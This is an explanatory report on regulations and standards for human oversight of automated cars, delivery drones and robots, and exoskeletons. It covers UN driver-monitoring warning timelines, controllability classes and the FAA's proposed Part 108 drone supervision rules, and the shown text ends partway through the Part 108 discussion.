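# Standards for human oversight of automated cars, delivery machines and rehabilitation robots

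## People in the loop of machines that sense, decide and act

In a cyber-physical system (CPS), software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include cars that steer themselves, delivery drones, power grids and many medical devices. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), written by a public working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines such systems as engineered networks of interacting physical and computational components. It lists nine aspects for engineers to consider, including "human", timing, data and trustworthiness. Most of these systems still depend on a person who supervises, rescues, teaches or wears them.

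A car with driver assistance holds its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front while the driver watches the road. A pavement delivery robot or a drone travels with nobody beside it, while a remote supervisor follows it on a screen and helps when it gets stuck. A patient relearning to walk wears a powered exoskeleton, a frame with motors at the joints, while a therapist supervises. Unlike the other machines, the exoskeleton controls a process that is partly the patient's own body. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) treats this as a distinguishing feature of medical systems generally. It proposes fitting the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) to particular patient profiles or populations.

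A CPS is learning-based when engineers have trained at least one safety-relevant part on data. That part may be a neural network that finds lane edges in a camera image, or a controller that estimates where an exoskeleton's wearer is in a stride. Engineers may retrain it later, or it may keep adapting in use. Much of the research literature calls such parts "learning-enabled components". Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, attributed their spread to simple design and the ability to keep learning, but called them difficult to assure. They worked with a remote-controlled car and the Simplex architecture, a known remedy that pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify.

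A trained component tends to do best in situations like those in its training data, so *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) attaches a calibrated measure of confidence to each decision. It aims for few wrong decisions, few false alarms and an answer in real time. A supervisor who gets too many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still finds assurance practice too fragmented to support guarantees about a whole vehicle or drone, now that both are beginning to use large general-purpose models.

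### What the person sees, can do and has time for

Researchers often sort human involvement into three arrangements, which Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, takes from earlier work on drones. With a human in the loop, the machine relies on a person to make decisions at key points. With a human on the loop, the machine runs more independently while a person supervises and can take control. Human-machine teaming is meant to be a partnership with shared goals. These labels are too coarse for a safety argument, which has to assign somebody a definite task. That task is the human role, and one person may hold several roles at once.

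| Human role | What the person sees | What the person can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising driver assistance | The road, the mirrors and a status display | Steer, brake, switch the system off | None to spare |
| Fallback user of a car that drives itself in some conditions | Possibly not the road, until an alert or an obvious fault | Resume driving or bring the car to a safe stop | Several seconds after an alert |
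| Remote assistant | Camera pictures, a map, the vehicle's request | Give advice or permission while the vehicle controls its own motion | As long as the vehicle can safely wait |
| Remote driver | Camera pictures that arrive with a delay | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | A driver's time, less the delay |
| Remote supervisor of delivery robots or drones | Status and alarms, often for several machines | Pause, reroute, recall or land a machine | Minutes for a parked robot, far less for a drone in trouble |
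| Therapist | The patient's posture and gait, the device settings | Change the assistance, steady the patient, stop the device | Minutes for a setting, a moment for a stumble |
| Wearer | Little of the mechanism, but feels its push | Resist, shift weight, stop walking | Less than one step |
| Teacher of a learning machine | The machine's behaviour as it learns | Interrupt and demonstrate the right action | A supervisor's time, with effects that last into later use |

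Remote assistance and remote driving are easy to confuse because both involve a person at a screen, but they differ in who controls the vehicle's motion. A remote assistant may tell a blocked vehicle that it can pass a parked lorry on the left, but the vehicle still plans the path and brakes if a child runs out, whereas a remote driver has to do the braking. SAE International, the engineering body that maintains the standard vocabulary of driving automation, added terms for remote support in 2021 (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021).

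Supervising a reliable machine is harder than it seems, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) set out in *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account, which draws on process plants and flight decks. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable still leave that operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate, including monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires manual skills that fade without practice and an understanding of the current state that takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual after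 a period of using less. A person cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more variables into account, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

This argument draws on plant experience and older studies. It identifies mechanisms but gives no failure rates for cars or robots, so later experiments on vigilance matter. The argument has lasted, however, and *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (Bocharov and Van Impe, 2024) describes two opposite risks for drivers of assisted cars. The system may be so poor that the driver constantly has to intervene, or so good that the driver stops supervising properly.

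Bainbridge also noted that much of the takeover problem disappears where shutting down is simple and cheap, because the machine can do it automatically, whereas an aircraft in the air has to be kept stable. A pavement robot can usually stop and wait for help, although stopping in the middle of a road crossing may be dangerous. A drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. An exoskeleton that goes limp in mid-step may drop its wearer.

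### The SAE levels

Of the three machines, only the car has a widely shared scale for dividing the work between person and machine, set out in SAE International's *J3016* (2021). *J3016* defines a "dynamic driving task" made up of steering, speed control, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination. Each level of the scale specifies which parts of the task the person does and which the machine does.

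SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but at either level the driver supervises continually. From Level 3 upwards the machine performs the whole driving task, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system works under defined conditions and needs a person to take over driving after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system also works under defined conditions, such as within one city centre, but doesn't need a person to keep the risk down. A Level 5 system works in all conditions in which people can drive. The September 2026 revision reworded the short labels for the levels to make the differences clearer. The 2021 edition had reserved "driver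 assistance" for Level 1, but people commonly use the phrase for Level 2 as well, which is the level that matters most for human oversight.

Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in what the person must do when something goes wrong. In SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the Level 2 driver performs the entire driving task immediately whenever the need arises. At Level 3, under the 2021 edition, the system is expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it issues a takeover request. The request goes to the fallback-ready user, whom FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) describes as qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive to both requests and evident failures. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they are not Level 4 because this is not guaranteed everywhere they operate.

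The scale describes design intent. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control switched on still has the role of driver, and the 2026 revision states that it is not a safety standard. A buyer can therefore learn from a level what the designer expects of the person, but not whether people manage it. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale, and found that the clarity it offers does not match what those audiences understand. They also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

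In practice the supervising driver is the common case. China's industry ministry put the share of passenger vehicles with Level 2 systems at 70.5 per cent, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Level 3 has meanwhile lost ground in Europe. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz is likely to do the same with its own, for reasons that include cost, weak demand and the manufacturer's liability while the system drives. ("Level 2+" is a trade label for advanced Level 2 systems and has no place on SAE's scale.)

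### Kinds of rule and their force

Laws, which legislatures make and courts and public authorities enforce, determine who is responsible for a machine and whether it may operate in public. A car can meet every technical requirement and still be unusable on public roads if the law doesn't allow it. S&P Global gives the example of UN Regulation 157, on Level 3 lane keeping, which each country has to write into national law before anyone can use the system on its roads. Only a few have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

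Type-approval regulations govern the product. A manufacturer may sell a vehicle type only after an authority has examined and approved it. Many of these rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body. Under a 1958 agreement, governments choose which UN regulations to apply, may make them compulsory at home, and recognise one another's approvals. Bocharov and Van Impe, who led the drafting group for the UN rules on Level 2 systems, counted 172 such regulations and 62 participating parties in early 2024. A second agreement, from 1998, produces global technical regulations, which participants implement through their own laws. The first of these on automated driving systems received formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

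Even within a binding regulation, the strictness of a requirement depends on its verb. In the draft that Bocharov and Van Impe presented, "shall" marks a requirement that the system must always meet. "Shall aim to" marks one that circumstances may prevent the system from meeting. "Shall be designed to" means that inspectors examine the design, because a performance test would reveal too little.

Voluntary standards come from committees at bodies such as SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where industry engineers write much of the text. A company can ignore them until a law cites them, a customer writes them into a contract or a court uses them to judge whether the company took reasonable care. Governments can also make them mandatory. China had a recommended standard for automated driving in 2024, and in August 2026 its industry ministry issued a mandatory version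 for Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect in July 2027.

ISO publishes technical specifications when a subject is still developing, and publicly available specifications to meet an urgent market need. Both are voluntary and require less agreement than a full international standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) is a technical specification on whether a Level 2 driver is ready to act. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is a publicly available specification and ISO's counterpart to the SAE levels.

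Guidance is not binding. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), which covers checking AI components, describes itself as an information report with "no mandatory requirements". The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under an SAE affiliate, issued a best practice for remote assistants in August 2026. According to AVSC (2026), it covers training, qualification, refresher courses, interface design and staff well-being. Such guidance can still matter a good deal where no binding rule covers the role.

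Euro NCAP, a programme supported by European governments, motoring clubs and insurers, tests new cars and publishes star ratings for consumers. It cannot stop a car from being sold, but manufacturers advertise good scores and design cars to earn them.

The teacher in the last row of the table fits poorly with most product rules, which are written for machines that have finished learning before anyone relies on them. *Efficient Human-in-the-loop Learning for Human-centric Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding from October 2024 to September 2027, centres on such a teacher. Its abstract on CPS-VO, written before the results, describes a person who guards a machine during training, steps in when its behaviour becomes unsafe and then demonstrates the correct action. The method is "reward-free", meaning that the machine learns without a programmed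 score. Hao Su leads the project, and Bolei Zhou leads a companion award also listed on CPS-VO. The investigators plan to build simulated human behaviour for driving and exoskeleton use, and then test the method in simulation and in the real world. They hope to contribute to best practices and standards in the automotive, package delivery and rehabilitation industries. However, the only test cases are assistive driving and exoskeletons, so any lessons for delivery will have to come from those two.

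### What each kind of evidence can show

Regulators already combine several kinds of evidence because each leaves gaps. Bocharov and Van Impe describe an audit of the manufacturer's documents, track tests for repeatability, public-road tests for realism, and reports from cars in service.

A careful reader can learn from the text of a rule what an authority or committee requires and what the rule omits, but not whether drivers or therapists can comply or whether they do.

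Controlled experiments are the best way to find causes. If researchers randomly assign drivers to two kinds of automation and stage the same hazard for both groups, they can attribute a clear difference in braking to the automation. But to see any takeovers in a one-hour session, researchers have to stage failures far more often than a good system produces them. Volunteers who know they are being watched may well also pay closer attention than commuters in their third year of owning the car.

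Service records do cover that third year, but they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. A count of crashes means little without the distance driven, and the draft UN rules asked manufacturers to report both every year. Accident investigations are much more detailed and sometimes reconstruct a driver's last seconds before the crash, but a single crash doesn't show how many other drivers met the same situation and coped.

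A formal model is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. Engineers can use it to settle a question for every case within the model's assumptions, including cases that no test driver has met. These assumptions usually include how the person behaves, for instance that the driver brakes within two seconds of an alert. The proof then applies only to drivers who brake in time, and engineers need experiments or service records to find out how many do.

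## What vehicle rules ask of the person in the driving seat

UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 cars, entered into force on 22 September 2024. It is the final version of the draft that Bocharov and Van Impe presented. It is a human-role requirement that includes numbers, and it states in checkable terms what a person must be able to do, in what conditions and how fast, and what the machine must do to make that possible.

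*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), keeps the driver responsible for the vehicle at all times. The driver-assistance system must be off whenever the car starts and may switch on only after the driver deliberately activates it. It may then assist only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the car can monitor the driver's attention, and the system has detected no fault that affects safety.

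### The warning sequence

The car must track the driver's eyes. It may also use head posture when the eyes are not visible or when head posture reveals inattention sooner. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away and does not look back triggers the following sequence.

| Time since the driver looked away | What must have happened by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
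|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Eyes-on request, normally a visual signal with a sound or vibration | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Stronger eyes-on request, always with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Direct control alert, telling the driver to take over at once | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | The car begins its own safe-stop response | 650 m |

The last ten seconds run from the stronger request at 8 seconds and overlap with the direct control alert, so the total is 18 seconds, not 23. All of these times are upper limits, and a manufacturer may start with a more urgent warning or give several at once. The car begins to respond only after 650 metres. If it then braked at a steady 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it would need another nine seconds and about 160 metres to stop. On a highway, a car that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move towards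 a slower or emergency lane before it stops, where that is possible and safe.

Drivers who watch the road can keep their hands off the wheel for longer than the 18-second limit that applies to drivers who look away. The car must issue the first hands-on request after 5 seconds without a hand on the wheel, but may delay it by up to 5 more if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must strengthen the request within 10 seconds and start the safe-stop response within another 10. A driver who watches the road with both hands off the wheel can therefore travel for 30 seconds, or nearly 1.1 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

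A driver who has looked away must look back for long enough to suit the situation, but the only figure given is a minimum of 200 milliseconds. Under the numerical limits alone, a driver could repeatedly read a phone for almost five seconds and look up for a fifth of a second without getting a warning. To address this, UNECE's text requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road. It sets no figure for these glances, so the strategy's effect depends largely on what each manufacturer proposes and each approval authority accepts.

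Euro NCAP's driver-monitoring criteria treat a single look away of three to four seconds as a long distraction. They also count a total of ten seconds of looking away within any thirty-second period as distraction, even if no single glance was long. The ratings Euro NCAP introduced in 2026 give more credit for continuous tracking of the eyes and head, and for detecting signs of impairment. A manufacturer that wants a good rating therefore has a reason to warn drivers earlier than the UN regulation requires.

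Regulation 171 also requires the car to lock the driver out of the system until the next start if the driver's inattention triggers the safe-stop response more than once.

The driver must be able to take control at any moment. Overriding the system's steering may take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control stays off until the driver deliberately restores it. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control only temporarily. The force limit is easy to test with a gauge, but meeting it shows only that a driver who has noticed a problem is strong enough to correct it.

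### What the wording secures

The adopted regulation keeps the draft's three strengths of wording ("shall", "shall aim to" and "shall be designed to"), and the choice of wording for each requirement matters a good deal.

The warning deadlines and the 50-newton limit are "shall" requirements, but the system only "shall aim to" detect when the car has reached a limit of its design, such as weather that its sensors cannot handle. Manufacturers may declare limits that the system cannot detect, if they satisfy the authority that this does not make the system unsafe. The driver may then be the only one who can notice them. The purpose of the whole sequence is to keep the driver engaged, which the system "shall be designed to" do. Inspectors therefore judge engagement from the design, and a car could meet every deadline in the table while its driver paid no attention to the traffic.

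UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems look for physical signs of disengagement and are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A driver who faces forward while thinking about a meeting therefore passes the eyes-on test. The regulation comes closest to addressing this by requiring the system to look for signs such as drowsiness when the driver has made no input for a long time.

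The regulation also depends on drivers knowing what the system cannot do. Manufacturers must provide free information in non-technical language about the system's limits, its warnings and how to override it, and must not mislead customers about its level of automation. But the regulation places no duties on drivers, and UNECE accepts that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that anyone reads or understands this information.

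### Controllability and foreseeable misuse

Regulation 171 defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs. The system's behaviour, including when it fails or switches off, must remain controllable given the driver's likely reaction time. Manufacturers can achieve this, for example, by limiting how sharply the system steers or by monitoring the driver. The regulation sets no minimum for this probability.

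ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, does attach probabilities, although they appear in its guidance and not among its binding clauses. Engineers place each hazard in one of four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers or other road users able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99 per cent or more |
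| C2 | Normally controllable | 90 to 99 per cent |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90 per cent |

They combine this class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the situation arises to get an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. A fault that could kill somebody in a situation that occurs on almost every drive requires level D in class C3, level C in C2, and only level B in C1. A manufacturer that expects drivers to cope may therefore build the electronics to a less demanding level.

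This makes the controllability class a claim about people, so it should rest on evidence about the people who will be in the seat. A sudden pull on the steering that may be a C1 hazard for somebody driving by hand could well be C3 for somebody who has supervised a reliable system for an hour and is looking at the passenger. Regulation 171 lets drivers look away like this for up to five seconds before the first warning. An engineer who borrows the class from an older car without automation will probably set it too low.

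ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, while ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed, such as when a lane-keeping camera mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway system in a town centre, can cause a hazard by itself. Indirect misuse, such as no longer watching the road, makes other hazards harder to control. A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 therefore cannot assume that drivers will be attentive just because the manual requires it. Regulation 171 similarly makes it a legal requirement for manufacturers to take effective measures against foreseeable misuse, but it does not specify how much misuse may remain.

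### The dispute over hands-off driving

The 2024 text left paragraphs "reserved" for hands-off driving and for system-initiated manoeuvres, in which the car notifies the driver and then starts to overtake, for instance, without waiting for consent. Amendments have since filled them in, beginning with a first series in 2025 that allowed both on highways. The second, the 02 series, extends system-initiated manoeuvres to other roads and also allows them while the car is not asking the driver to hold the wheel, according to a summary in *UN R171* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The same amendments strengthen driver monitoring and set out what manufacturers must report to authorities about safety-critical occurrences.

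WP.29's administrative committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to the secretariat's note in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, but it does not apply yet. UNECE first notifies the participating governments, and the adopted text then enters into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives expected dates in October for the rules that WP.29 adopted in March 2026, about seven months after adoption. At the same pace, the 02 series would enter into force in January 2027, although the secretariat's note gives no date.

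When GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles, discussed the draft in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that the extensions to hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending them again. Norway raised a similar question. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* reproduces the answers, neither of which contained any figures. The chair of the drafting group said that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. GRVA's chair said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from any delegation would be welcome.

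The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road safety group, objected later that month in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026). It argues, much as Bainbridge did, that better systems will make drivers less attentive, even though drivers remain fully responsible in law. It adds that eye-tracking cannot detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it, which UNECE concedes. The claim about attention is a prediction that needs support from experiments and crash records. ETSC also complains that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, so Europe would be slow to find out if the prediction came true.

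Manufacturers reply that a camera pointed at the eyes measures attention better than a sensor in the steering wheel, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. That argument is plausible. They also cite mileage, such as General Motors' 2025 report that its customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise, its hands-free system for mapped roads in North America, with no reported crash attributed to the technology. This figure does little to settle whether hands-off supervision is as safe as hands-on, because it comes without a comparison group of similar drivers on the same roads with their hands on the wheel. It may also leave out crashes blamed on a driver who failed to supervise, which are the crashes that worry ETSC.

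GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposed supplement to the first series that would also let cars withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. One version that GlobalAutoRegs summarises excludes roads with marked pedestrian crossings, or with rail crossings or intersections at grade. In May 2026 China's expert objected that the concept did not fit Chinese road classes, and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring. GRVA nevertheless sent the supplement forward for a vote in November.

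The 2024 text forbids a system from starting a manoeuvre when it detects that the driver is disengaged, but a driver can also lose attention halfway through one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a British proposal to require manufacturers to describe what the car does when this happens.

### Fallback users of automated cars

At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, so UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two separate signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or an input to the controls. If it has not, it warns the driver and, after at most 15 seconds of warning, signals them to take over.

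When the car asks the driver to take over, it must strengthen the warning within four seconds and normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a stopping manoeuvre. In a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds should be enough for somebody doing something undemanding on a clear road, but perhaps not for somebody concentrating on a difficult task who looks up at a complicated scene.

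Regulation 171 sets the maximum time a car may allow its driver to go without supervising, while Regulation 157 sets the minimum time a car must keep driving for someone who was entitled to stop supervising.

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted much broader rules for automated driving systems in two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, both texts cover Levels 3 to 5 and require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

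The UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) contain fewer fixed limits than Regulation 157. A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security products, explains that an "ADSF-1" feature needs a fallback user who takes over on request, while an "ADSF-2" feature does not. An ADSF-1 feature must verify that the user is ready before handing over control. If there is no user, or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which in practice usually means a controlled stop.

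How the car should verify readiness remains contested. By October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC had submitted a set of change requests, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They concern the deactivation procedure, the steps by which the system gives up control, and they reveal a good deal about what its opponents in the hands-off dispute think the adopted text leaves open:

- The text does not clearly define when a deactivation that the system starts has begun. The sponsors want it to be clear that an early notice to get ready does not start the procedure.
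- A reader could take the text to mean that the system must begin handing over whenever the user asks. They want an ADSF-2 system to do so only if it can assess that the user is available to drive.
- The test of whether a user is "suitably engaged" refers to where they are looking. The sponsors would also require the user to be in a physical position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover.
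- They want films and other activities that the car provides, and that are permitted only during automated driving, to stop when the procedure starts. Warnings would continue throughout, and grow stronger if the user was not re-engaging within the expected time.
- The system would give up control gradually and could take it back if the car was becoming unsafe. If the time ran out and the user was still not engaged, the car would have to go to a mitigated risk condition.

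The requests refer to the time available for transition, which depends on the situation, and do not propose a figure like Regulation 157's ten seconds. One argument for this is that ten seconds may be too long when a lane is about to close, or too short when the user has been asleep. The drawback is that authorities have to judge each manufacturer's estimate of how quickly its customers can recover, and they may disagree.

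Guidance is meant to reduce that variation. Drafts from April and May 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divide the area relevant to driving into zones such as the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instrument display. Under these drafts, a user may need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the situation. The display counts as relevant to driving, although the dashboard does not under Regulation 171. The guidance adds no new obligations. The group responsible for amending the rules themselves holds its first official meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

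Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, put this roughly one month away, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is much more likely, because the six-month period for objections rules out a date in July. Global Technical Regulation 26 has no single date of effect. WP.29's vote established it, but when it takes effect in each country depends on that country's own rules.

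### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own cars, so no authority checks the warning sequence of a Level 2 system before it goes on sale, and no federal standard sets deadlines like those in Regulation 171. Once the cars are on sale, manufacturers have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate and order recalls. ETSC considers this an advantage over Europe, where authorities check more before a sale but collect less information centrally afterwards.

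NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public in January whether the draft global regulation on automated driving was feasible, whether it conflicted with existing US safety standards and how it would affect innovation. Now that WP.29 has adopted the regulation, the United States is expected either to begin incorporating some or all of it or to explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the interface between the system and its users. Comments are open until at least July 2027, so any US rule on fallback users seems some way off.

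China is moving faster towards binding rules. Its representative told GRVA that the country's new mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 follows the draft global regulation but adds more detailed provisions. 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the standard strengthens user training and information to prevent misuse and excessive trust. This goes further than Regulation 171, which only requires manufacturers to make the information available. China is also preparing a national standard for driver assistance, and its representative's questions about evidence in January suggest that it may not copy the UN's hands-off provisions.

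## Rules for people who supervise delivery machines and driverless vehicles from a distance

The person responsible for a delivery drone or pavement robot may be many kilometres away and may be supervising several machines at once. Rules for that person can cover their training, their place of work, the delay in the link to the machine and how many machines they may supervise at once.

Delay matters most to remote drivers, because they steer the vehicle. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the driver of a van travelling at 50 km/h sees it about four metres behind its actual position. Remote assistants do not steer, so they can tolerate a longer delay.

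### The remote pilot in US drone law

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) mainly through the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 107* (2025). It makes one person, the "remote pilot in command", directly responsible for each flight and gives that person the final say over it. Pilots must pass a knowledge test to get a remote pilot certificate, then take refresher training every two years. Normally the pilot or a visual observer must be able to see the drone, and nobody may act as pilot for two drones at the same time. The FAA can waive both limits.

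These rules suit photographers better than delivery companies, because the FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight rule for a business that carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies have therefore had to use Part 135, which was written for small airlines and charter operators, with exemptions from the parts that make no sense for an aircraft without a cockpit. This route is slow, and only seven drone operators hold Part 135 certificates, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). The trade publication Commercial UAV News calls the principle of one pilot per drone a bottleneck for large-scale logistics.

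### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight at or below 400 feet. The rules are not yet law; White House regulatory reviewers have had the final version since 10 July 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Congress set a deadline of 7 December. The final text may differ from the proposal, but probably not by much. The Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, told an industry event that what is already public "is very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

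The biggest change is that responsibility would move from the pilot, under Part 107, to the company, under Part 108, as SkyTrade's *Drone Law Expert Guide* explains. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two supervisory roles within the company, neither of which requires a pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including making sure staff have the right training. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary.

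In its proposal, quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA reasons that the industry relies on technology partly because a drone has nobody on board to keep the flight safe. DroneXL adds that the people who remain would mainly check that the automation is working and, if it failed, would have very little control over the aircraft.

A flight coordinator would need at least five hours' supervised experience with the specific make and model of aircraft, and five hours on it every twelve months to stay current, according to the training company Pilot Institute. The company operating the aircraft would also have to teach its staff the regulations, the aircraft's limits and the procedures for flying over people. Holders of an operating certificate, which the FAA would require for larger or riskier operations, would also need a formal training programme.

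Five hours of training is enough to learn an interface, but probably not enough to learn how to handle an emergency. If a drone model needs human help once in every 500 flight hours, a trainee who watches one for five hours has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing that happen. This is Bainbridge's problem again, in which supervisors get less practice as automation improves. Simulated failures could provide that practice, so the content of the company's training matters more than the number of hours.

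The FAA's proposed rule sets no universal ratio of aircraft to coordinators. The aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that section 108.210(b) would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. Pilot Institute adds that the manufacturer would have to state the ratio in its manual, and that the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly several drones case by case.

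The manufacturer knows best how its drones fail, but it also has a commercial reason to publish a high ratio of drones to coordinators, because customers save on staff. The words "and emergency" are therefore the important part of the requirement. A thunderstorm or a network failure can affect every drone in the area at once. If one coordinator had 20 drones and spent 30 seconds on each, the last would wait nine and a half minutes. A ratio that works in normal conditions could be far too high in such a case. Experiments on how many machines one person can supervise would be better evidence than records of shifts without emergencies.

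Some flights might have no coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet presents both the coordinator and the operations supervisor as required for certificated operators, but a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, says that companies would designate coordinators "as needed". SkyTrade's guide says that a flight needs one only where the manufacturer's operating instructions require it. A manufacturer confident enough in its automation could then omit the role from its instructions, subject to the FAA's acceptance of the aircraft. The operations supervisor would still be responsible for the flight but would not be watching it.

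The proposal does limit fleet size. A company with a package delivery permit, the less strict of the two kinds of authorisation, could use up to 100 drones, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Each drone could weigh up to 55 pounds with its load, and the company could not fly over the most densely populated areas. The other kind of authorisation, a certificate, would often remove the cap on numbers. But a fleet limit does little to protect a coordinator from overload, since a company with 100 drones could employ two coordinators or twenty.

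**Working hours and place of work.** Staff could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. These limits address tiredness, but not the loss of attention that Bainbridge described. The company would also need a principal base in the United States, but this rule does not determine where each coordinator sits. Only the recreational permit limits the distance between the drone and the coordinator, to ten nautical miles.

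Software would take over much of what a pilot does today. The drone would have to keep itself stable in normal and abnormal conditions, detect aircraft that broadcast their position, and avoid them automatically. Drones flying over the most crowded areas would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Separate companies, or the operator itself, would run data services that compare planned routes and keep drones apart.

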